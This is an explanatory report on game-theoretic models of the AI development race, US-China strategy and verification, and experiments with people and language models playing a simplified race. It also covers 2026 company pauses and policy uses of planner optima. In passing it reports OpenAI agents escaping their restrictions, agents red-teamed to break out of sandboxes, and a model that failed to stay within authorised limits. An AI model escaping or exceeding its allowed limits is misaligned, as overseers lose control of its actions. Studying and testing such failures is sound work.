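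The states in that model always know how far each has got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask what happens when they may not. They add luck to the race in *Racing to the Precipice*, so that the state with the better performance, meaning its capability minus its precautions, no longer always wins. State A's chance of winning is:

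1 / (1 + e^(−m(k_A − k_B)))

where k_A and k_B are the two states' performance and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If m is zero, performance makes no difference. As m grows, even a tiny advantage is enough to win.

Suppose two states know that they are equally capable and take the same precautions, s. If one reduces its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each extra win is worth s times the enmity. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters in the half of cases in which it wins. The gain equals the loss when:

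s = 2/(m × enmity), or full precautions if this exceeds 1.

The next table gives the risk of disaster, calculated by solving the model, when enmity is 0.9 and each state knows the other's capability. A gap of 1 equals the performance a state gives up by taking full precautions.

| Decisiveness, m | Chance that a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Risk if equally capable | Risk with a gap of 0.5 | Risk with a gap of 1 |
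|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% | 46% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% | 54% | 4% |

Information about capabilities can therefore reduce or increase risk, because states that learn they are far apart mostly stop competing, while states that learn they are close may abandon most of their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than secrecy only if the race is highly decisive. In their example with an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes riskier when the decisiveness parameter, m, reaches 6. Armstrong and colleagues found openness more dangerous partly because they assumed, in effect, that m was infinite.

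States take fewer precautions if the loser's tests are as dangerous as the winner's, because each state's caution then partly protects a victory for its enemy, which it values little. With an enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, this cuts precautions by up to 45%. AI probably resembles this case, since laboratories in both countries build and test powerful systems before anyone has won.

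Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and low when researchers are still looking for a method that works. They illustrate the shift from low to high with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States was spending heavily to build it. If AI keeps improving predictably as developers add computing power, the AI race may already be closer to the 1942 stage.

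Emery-Xu and colleagues' other historical cases are less convincing as tests. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. They interpret this as a state taking risks because it thought itself weak. But the danger came from having more missiles, whereas in their model it comes from building a technology carelessly. The case does show that a government can badly misjudge its rival's strength.

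### Four strategies for the United States and China

Writers on US-China rivalry draw opposite lessons from this kind of reasoning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should secure a clear lead so that it could slow down for safety at the critical moment. Others argue more generally that stronger states deter attack, so pausing for safety checks leaves a country vulnerable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sets out this argument in order to oppose it.

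The table gives some support to Aschenbrenner. When m is 6, widening the gap from 0 to 1 lowers the risk from 63% to 10%. A smaller lead helps much less. With a gap of 0.5, the state behind takes only 29% of full precautions and still wins 28% of the time. The leader also has to use its advantage for safety and avoid losing it. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, points out that perfect security is impossible. A rival that stole a finished system could erase a two-year lead in a day.

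This strategy requires the leader to know how far behind its rival is, including in any secret programme. The rival must also believe it is that far behind, or it may take risks in the hope of winning. Inspections could show both sides the size of the gap, but if the gap turned out to be small, both might cut precautions further.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to prevent anyone from winning outright. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state racing for dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites it as a way the two countries might sustain cooperation.

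Suppose a successful dash is worth 10 to a state and sabotage costs it 5. The threat deters the state if its rival would stop more than 67% of dashes in time. If a state that held back also had a 20% chance of being sabotaged by mistake, restraint would be worth less and the rival would have to stop more than 73%. Intelligence agencies would therefore need to recognize a dash early and distinguish it from ordinary commercial progress. That distinction may be hard to make when companies train larger models every few months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) records disagreement about the plan, including a paper by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how the plan would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence.

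Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, because the belief that motivates it is also a reason to expect war or loss of control. Governments race because they believe superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If they are right, rivals have a strong reason to attack before that country finishes, and a country that does finish may be unable to control so powerful a system.

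The argument is weaker against a government that expects a large but not decisive advantage, or that trusts its own engineers. Persuading such a government would take evidence about the technology, not just about what its rival was doing. One example would be tests that showed advanced systems escaping control and that officials in both countries could repeat.

Others favour a negotiated slowdown with verification. More than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace frontier AI, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact that a leader and a laggard would keep without outside enforcement. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Stafford and Trager find that when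 winning is worth a great deal, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. This is presumably because a laggard close behind has too much to give up and one far behind has too little to offer.

### How good verification would have to be

Inspections under an AI treaty can be imperfect, as long as they make each side confident enough that the other is holding back. How much confidence is required depends on the danger. The next table uses the required confidence from the stag hunt described earlier, in which doom is nine times as bad as winning is good.

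Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is keeping the agreement. Inspectors then visit and find nothing. They never accuse an honest country, but they may miss a secret programme. The last column shows the share of secret programmes inspectors would have to catch for a clean report to justify restraint.

| Probability of doom if someone builds | Confidence in the rival required | Share of secret programmes that inspectors must catch |
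|---|---|---|
| 11% | 90% | 95% |
| 15% | 63% | 75% |
| 20% | 44% | 46% |
| 50% | 11% | None |

In the last row, the government is already confident enough without inspections. A government that took the danger less seriously would need much better inspectors, so disagreeing about the risk also means disagreeing about whether a treaty could work. To be useful, inspectors must also find a secret programme before it finishes, just as Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain restraint only if they discover a breakaway soon enough to respond.

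Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI is harder to verify than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes and more actors can build them. He calls verification impossible. He also rates advanced AI as orders of magnitude harder to govern than past problems, though any such index depends heavily on how its author scores each case. The paper is preliminary, and he wrote it with AI assistance.

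Dasdan has a point about the mixture of uses, since an inspector who found a large data centre would still have to learn what its owners were training there. But even if perfect verification is impossible, a detection rate of 46% or 75% may be within reach. The largest training projects need many specialized chips, and the United States and China hold most of the world's supply, so inspectors would know where to start. Inspection would become harder if developers learned to build dangerous systems with much less computing power.

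### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit later that month, they agreed on regular talks and an incident channel, but the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) use different names for the subject. The White House refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text refers to AI. A treaty that limited superintelligence in the stricter sense would need a definition that both sides accepted.

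In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue aims to let the two countries warn each other quickly of a serious incident and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

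Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, was less specific, saying that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled in the days that followed, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

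These steps address some of the dangers in the models. A working communication channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack or a bid for dominance, which would make deterrence less likely to trigger retaliation by mistake. Shared testing methods could bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together. But if these methods made systems only slightly safer, they could also make each side more willing to deploy them, as Stafford and colleagues warn.

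The published terms do not limit how fast or how far either country may develop AI, or allow either to inspect the other's laboratories. The United States is also still pursuing a lead. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that it would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments remain divided over chips and export controls. Xi has said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI seems to rule out a negotiated slowdown for as long as it lasts.

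## Whether developers and governments behave as the race models assume

In most of these games, a developer or a state decides whether to race by guessing what its rival will do, but the models don't explain how it forms that guess. Researchers have begun to study this by having volunteers and language models play a simplified AI race. The conduct of real companies and governments in 2026 is harder to interpret, but it is evidence about the people who actually make the decisions.

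### Volunteers in a simplified race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment completed by 340 of the 471 people recruited online. Each participant ran a company competing against one run by another participant. In every round, the two chose at the same time between a Safe step, which moved their company forward by 1, and an Unsafe step, which moved it forward by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

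The company that got further won a prize of 100 points, which the two shared if they tied. But a winner that had taken Unsafe steps could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of its steps that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A company that lost the race faced no setback, even if it had taken Unsafe steps.

The table shows what these rules imply for a race of nine rounds, the average length. The figures are expected points per player.

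| Maximum risk of a setback | Both always Safe | One Unsafe step against a rival who is always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

At every level of risk, a single Unsafe step is enough to take the whole prize from a rival who never responds. If both players race throughout, they do slightly better than under mutual restraint when the maximum risk is 10%, but lose almost everything when it is 90%.

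Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected people who liked gambling in a separate test to take more Unsafe steps, and found no clear sign of that either. They added the 10% group later, and Unsafe steps were somewhat more common there. (One of their captions has this the other way round, but their regression estimates and discussion point to more Unsafe play at 10%.)

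The rival's last move better predicted what participants did. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe step as after a Safe one. This resembles the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it also means that one reckless move can set off others. However, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had found nothing. The link is weaker and narrowly misses statistical significance in the type of analysis they had originally planned, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout.

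The evidence for the claim in their title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is also mixed. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But for participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the same estimates imply that being one step further ahead raised the odds of choosing it again by about a fifth. Falling behind may therefore tempt people who have been holding back more than people who are already racing.

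### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-company race and compared 420 model runs with the choices of 340 people over the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
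| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. People varied much more from one another than copies of any one model did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to group similar runs and found eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among the people, while every run by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

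Similar averages can also come from different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano's share of Unsafe choices was within two percentage points of the human average, but about half of its runs matched none of the common patterns. The rival's last move was the best predictor of choices for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the companies was the best predictor for GPT-5-nano, and the stated risk was the best predictor for two of the Gemini models.

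It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. But it worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The other models, which did not take the full test, may have done better.

Small changes in the prompt's wording could also reverse a result. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which is consistent with a fear of falling behind. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

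### Why boards and governments may act differently

In these experiments a setback harms only the winner, whereas in most race models a disaster harms everyone. A company that is behind can therefore take Unsafe steps at no risk unless it catches up. This makes reckless catching up more attractive than it would be if the danger were shared, and the experiments cannot show whether a shared danger makes rivals more careful.

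Participants also had two minutes for each decision and could see their rival's progress, earnings and accumulated risk. A company's directors have weeks to decide, and their lawyers, shareholders and employees may object or leave. Directors often don't know what a rival is training, but unlike the participants, they can negotiate with competitors or ask for a law. Governments have still more options, including sabotage and trade restrictions. The human experiment gives some reason to think that people respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, but it doesn't show how strongly a board or a cabinet would do so.

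### What would distinguish racing from restraint

A company that slows down may still be racing. It might have found a fault that would drive customers away, or it might be far enough ahead to delay by a month and stay in first place. The table compares how companies would be expected to behave if they were racing and if they were restraining one another.

| Conduct | If companies are racing | If companies are restraining one another |
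|---|---|---|
| Calling on everyone to slow down | Likely, since all may prefer a joint slowdown | Likely |
| Pausing after a failure of one's own system | Likely, if the fault threatens the business | Likely |
| Delaying by less than one's lead | Possible, since the company stays in front | Likely |
| Delaying by more than one's lead | Unlikely | Possible, if rivals are expected to slow down too |
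| Slowing down because a rival has | Partly, in some models | Likely, to the same pace |

Only the last two rows help much to distinguish the two views, and even the last does so imperfectly. In Gan's race model, rivals also slow down somewhat when one laboratory becomes more cautious, so a partial slowdown by rivals would fit either view. A slowdown that fully matched the first laboratory's would be evidence of restraint.

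### Pledges and calls to slow down

Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A race model predicts this, because a company that paused while level with its rivals would give up the prize and remove little of the danger. But a company practising conditional restraint would also avoid promising an unconditional pause, since its rivals could then race without fear of a response. The change is evidence against the idea that Anthropic would restrain itself whatever its rivals did, but it does not show whether the company is racing or practising conditional restraint.

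By June, Anthropic was offering to slow down if every rival did the same, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. The blogger calls this a pledge the company will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. A company that sincerely wanted restraint would make this offer in a stag hunt, but an insincere company in a prisoner's dilemma could also make it without giving anything up.

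In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), the signatories ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI. One version lists 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter is evidence of what people in the industry believe, since people who thought everyone gained from the race would have little reason to sign it. But it does not show whether the signatories' employers would hold back if their rivals did, as they would in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

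On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. It proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordinating with authoritarian governments. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

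AI company leaders responded differently to Anthropic CEO Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, supported the call. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release does little about dangers that arise inside a laboratory, including Amodei's main worry, AI systems that help build their own successors. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied there was no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety concerns.

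Endorsing a joint slowdown requires little sacrifice, so both views predict the endorsements. Letting evaluators in would be a more serious step, because it could shorten the lag that makes restraint hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But it could do so only if the evaluators reported how fast a company was advancing, as well as whether it followed its own safety rules, and competitors could see those reports.

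The companies also have a legal reason to avoid a formal agreement, since regulators might treat competitors who agreed to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The lack of an agreement therefore doesn't show that the companies don't want one.

### Whether the pauses cost anything

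OpenAI paused its most advanced training twice in 2026, each time after its AI agents had escaped their restrictions. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work in August. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found.

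The September pause ended when OpenAI judged its own safeguards good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October and that the company announced this on 23 October. A rival that had also paused and was relying on public announcements would have learned of the restart 22 days late, twice the length of the pause. With such a lag, rivals would find it hard to sustain restraint that depends on watching each other.

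Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a release hurts a company more than an 11-day pause, since customers may go elsewhere. But a company whose product might attack outsiders also faces lawsuits and lost business, so even a company that cared only about winning could have reason to hold the product back. OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release are therefore consistent with both views.

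Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed *pretraining* of its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and that the aim was better security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, according to UA.News.

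Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would lose about half of its lead if it was three months ahead, and could fall behind if it was level with its rivals. The first case is much easier to explain with a race model than the second, and outsiders don't know which one applies.

Anthropic may also lose less than six weeks of progress. In a note that UA.News describes, Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects are continuing and should make up part of the lost time. One main purpose of the delay is to protect the model from theft, and that protection would also help a company that only wanted to keep its lead. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning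 of Amodei's announcement, although index funds were also due to buy the stock that day.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the original schedule, but the blogger believes that the company postponed something. It had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement to them could have had legal consequences. The company also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. That warning is better evidence of a real sacrifice than a public essay, though companies warn investors of many risks that never materialise.

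Anthropic has also barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on more capable models for 14 days after training. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company is asking for a common wait at least four times as long as the one it has adopted alone. A developer would do this if it wanted more caution but feared falling behind. It might also do this if it expected the rule to hurt its competitors more, and critics say such rules protect established companies.

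### Whether rivals followed

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Amodei's second essay within hours by proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had reliable safeguards before moving to the next level. As UA.News describes it, the proposal does not set out a role for governments or consequences for a company that broke the rules. It is a plan for joint restraint and does not include a delay by OpenAI to match Anthropic's.

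Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. They were among the 12 models that Amar Ujala counted from the four leading American companies in about six weeks, soon after the public support for a slower pace. On its face, the companies all appear to be racing despite endorsing restraint.

But releases are a poor measure of current development speed. A company can release a model that it finished training months earlier while postponing the next one, as Anthropic did in November. Rivals probably could not have copied Anthropic's delay before the company disclosed it to investors on 26 October, and any resulting slowdown in training might not show up in releases until well into 2027. Data on how much computing power each company was using for training would be more informative, but companies do not usually publish it.

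Even a continued race would not show that restraint is impossible. Firms that are able to restrain each other may still race because each expects the other to, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Finding out whether AI companies are in that position would require seeing what one did once it was confident that its rivals had slowed down. No leading company appears to have had that confidence in 2026.

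Anthropic's delay will be a small test of the race models' assumptions in January. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if the security and alignment work is not good enough by then. An extension after a rival had caught up would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks of delay, because Anthropic would no longer have a lead to give up.

### How governments have responded

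The Trump administration has mostly behaved as a race model would predict. President Trump was sceptical of the September calls to slow down, according to UA.News, and his government has continued to restrict chip sales to China while discussing AI safety with it. But even a government with no rival would refuse to slow down if it thought AI was fairly safe or highly valued faster growth. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how the administration would respond if China offered a slowdown that inspectors could verify. No such offer appears in the published accounts of their talks.

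On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement for the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so a company could sign it and keep racing. A company that wanted mutual restraint would also sign, so signing isn't evidence of whether companies race as the models assume. The auditors could eventually provide such evidence if they recorded when each company started and stopped training its most capable models.

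Amodei's position on China combines restraint with competition. He wants American companies to slow down, but not so much that China overtakes the United States and its allies, and he supports tighter chip controls and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The companies would give up part of the American lead to work on safety, while the government tried to preserve the rest. This resembles Aschenbrenner's strategy more than a pact between equals, and Chinese leaders could reasonably see the chip controls as racing even if American laboratories slowed down.

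## What a planner's optimum can be used for when no one can impose it

Company heads and governments can each change the speed of AI development a little, but none of them can set it. According to Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions, and hopes they will help people think more clearly about AI.

An optimum that nobody can impose could still help in five ways. It could show how much a race reduces welfare, whether going slightly faster or slower would be better, how strict a tax or standard should be, what rivals might aim for in negotiations, and whether the present risk is too high even on assumptions that favour speed. Governments have already tried some of these uses for climate change, where economists computed a planner's optimum in the early 1990s.

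### How much a race costs

When two countries shared one risk of 1% a year, welfare was 6.00 under the planner and 5.81 when each country chose for itself. Jones's formula can convert this 0.19 difference in utility into consumption, which is easier to judge. With γ = 2, people would have a utility of 5.81 if nobody used AI and everyone consumed 16% less than today. The lack of coordination therefore costs each person the equivalent of about $6,300 a year.

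| Risk per year of use in either country | Welfare under the planner | Welfare when countries choose | Equivalent loss of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.60 | 6.57 | 6% |
| 0.5% | 6.08 | 5.97 | 11% |
| 1% | 6.00 | 5.81 | 16% |
| 2% | 6.00 | 6.00 | None |

These amounts are the most that an agreement could be worth to the two countries, so the countries should spend no more than that on inspectors and enforcement. A prize for finishing first would add to the loss. In Currie's race between two teams, where γ is 1, the fall in utility from 6.7 to 4.9 is equivalent to losing 83% of consumption.

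The size of the loss depends heavily on γ. At a risk of 1%, the two countries lose the equivalent of 16% of consumption if γ is 2 and 78% if it is 1. Estimating the loss also requires a model of how the rivals behave, which is harder to get right than a model of what a planner would choose. But the countries would gain from coordinating under both values of γ, so a government can rely on that conclusion more than on either percentage.

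### Whether a small change in pace is welcome

Some policies would probably slow AI a little, though governments adopt or reject them mostly for other reasons. Bostrom's examples are restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centres, and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers. He thinks policymakers would benefit from knowing whether the slowdown is good or bad.

His timing model can be used to answer this for a one-month delay in launching superintelligence. Suppose safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year. The delay adds 4.8 years to the average person's life expectancy if the risk is now 50%, but subtracts 2.1 years if it is 5%. These numbers are large because survivors in the model can expect to live for 1,400 years. The delay raises life expectancy only if the risk is above about 19%, so an official who distrusted the exact figures would only need to decide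 whether the risk was above or below that level.

In the model, a month's delay gives the whole world an extra month of safety work, but none of Bostrom's three measures works that way. Export restrictions slow one country and may widen another's lead. A tax on data centres in one country may send construction abroad, and it also raises the price of computing for safety researchers. Employment laws probably slow the use of AI in offices more than the development of new systems. The model is a better guide to measures that slow all the leading developers about equally without hindering safety work.

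### How strict a tax or a standard should be

A regulator can use a planner's model to put a value on the expected harm that a corrective tax should charge for. At Jones's figure of $10 million a life, a system that adds one chance in 3.4 million to the risk that all of the roughly 340 million Americans die causes an expected loss of $1 billion. If it adds one chance in 34,000, the loss is $100 billion. No test available today could reliably tell these two systems apart, so a regulator that knew the value of a life would still not know which tax to charge.

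A budget for safety research requires less precision. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones says that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP on reducing AI risk, or more than $310 billion a year, which he calls "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggests that a tax on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI systems, could pay for some of it. The tax rate would not have to match the harm done with each chip, because the tax would be meant to raise money. But the best amount of spending is zero in about a third of Jones's simulations, so even the case for a large budget is uncertain.

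A standard that capped the probability of catastrophe would have the same measurement problem as a corrective tax. Regulators would instead have to set requirements they could check, such as protecting a model from theft or showing that it stays within its authorised limits. They could use the planner's optimum to help decide how strict those requirements should be, but not to determine which ones would make a system safe.

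### What rivals might aim for in negotiations

Negotiators can compare a proposal both with the planner's optimum and with what would happen if they failed to agree. At a risk of 0.5% a year, each of the two countries would run AI for 11 years without an agreement, while the planner would choose 4.5 years for each. A treaty that limited each country to 8 years would be far from the optimum, yet it would achieve about two-thirds of the possible gain.

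The first cuts are the most valuable because the country making them gives up little. A country that chooses 11 years of AI use hardly benefits from the eleventh, because that year's extra growth barely outweighs the country's own share of the danger. Giving up that year still spares the other country all the risk it would have faced from it. Negotiators can therefore start reducing AI use before they agree on how far to reduce it.

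The optimum is less useful as a common goal if each government calculates its own. A government that wanted to move faster could assume higher growth or a lower risk of extinction, and nobody could prove those assumptions wrong.

### Whether the present risk is too high on any reasonable assumptions

If every uncertain assumption in a model is settled in favour of speed and waiting is still optimal, then the world is moving too fast under less favourable assumptions as well. If launching is optimal instead, we can't conclude anything from it, because the assumptions were chosen to favour launching.

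Bostrom's simplest model is of little use for this, since it accepts any risk below 97%. His timing model is more demanding because it compares launching now with launching later. In that model, making life after AI better brings the launch forward only up to a limit. The limit is not in his paper, but his formulas imply it. If life after AI is so good that life before it counts for nothing in comparison, the population should stop waiting when the risk falls to:

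p* = (m₀ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), ρ is the discount rate, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk.

| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 2.3% |

Discounting raises the limit here because impatient people dislike putting off a much better life. Even so, someone who discounts the future at 3%, ignores later generations and expects AI to bring paradise should want the launch delayed if she thinks that catastrophe is 15% likely and that another year of work would halve the risk. Counting later generations would strengthen the case for waiting, since a year's delay would harm them little and extinction would prevent them from existing.

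Other dangers could grow while the world waited. Bostrom considers a case in which near-superintelligent systems double the death rate. In the middle row of the table, that would raise the limit with discounting from 7.4% to about 10%, still below this person's estimate of the risk.

Her conclusion is about the whole world. It would not follow that one developer should wait while its rivals carried on.

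### Why a step towards the optimum can make things worse

An economy reaches the planner's optimum when it meets a set of conditions. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when some of these conditions are unmet, meeting one more can do harm, contrary to the common assumption among economists that it would always help. Their *theory of the second best* holds that if one condition is out of reach, the best available outcome may require departing from the others too.

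An invented example shows how this could happen with AI. A cautious developer's system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a reckless rival's would have 15%. Only the winner deploys its system. If the cautious developer has a 60% chance of winning, the total risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15%, or 9%.

A planner who controlled both developers would make both take more care. Suppose instead that only the cautious developer slows down. This cuts the risk from its own system to 3% but lowers its chance of winning to 30%. The total risk rises to 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 15%, or 11.4%. With a large lead, the same decision makes the world safer:

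| Cautious developer's position | Its chance of winning | Risk from its system | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead, full speed | 60% | 5% | 9.0% |
| Small lead, slows down | 30% | 3% | 11.4% |
| Large lead, full speed | 95% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Large lead, slows down | 90% | 3% | 4.2% |

At these risk levels, slowing down helps only if the cautious developer keeps more than five-sixths of its original chance of winning. If that chance started at 60%, it would have to stay above 50%. Slowing down would also help if the reckless developer responded by cutting its risk from 15% to below 11.6%.

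The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who lack the information to find the second best should follow the rules for the planner's optimum anyway. In *Generality Versus Context-Specificity*, Lipsey replies that Ng's own assumptions favour leaving things as they are, and that under more realistic assumptions the right policy always depends on the circumstances. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* adds an example of how much damage Ng's advice could do. Advising developers to slow down whenever the planner would slow the world down carries a similar danger.

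In the example above, second-best theory identifies what a cautious developer needs to find out, which is how much of its chance of winning it would lose. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a Cato Journal article, dismisses the whole theory as useful on a blackboard but incapable of advancing debate on public issues. That criticism is fair when the theory offers only a general warning that reforms may backfire, which doesn't help anyone choose a reform.

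Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, concluded that practical advice needs "more parochial objective functions than community welfare". An adviser to one government or company might follow him by dropping the welfare of all humanity as the goal and asking which of the client's options would most reduce the total risk of catastrophe.

### Why the world's risk cutoff does not license one firm

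With γ = 2 and no gain in life expectancy, Jones's planner would accept a 4.9% risk of extinction. That cutoff is the most the world should risk for all of AI's benefits, so a firm whose new system carried a 4% risk could not conclude that it was free to launch. If four firms each took an independent 4.9% risk, the total risk would be 18%. Once one firm's system was delivering faster growth, a second system would add less benefit and so justify less risk.

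The cutoff also compares a world with AI to a world without it, but a firm with rivals may expect someone else to build AI if it does not. The firm could argue that it is safer than whoever would win in its place. Jones told Gilson that this reasoning is part of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory thinks "maybe I'm safer than the other people" and therefore joins the race.

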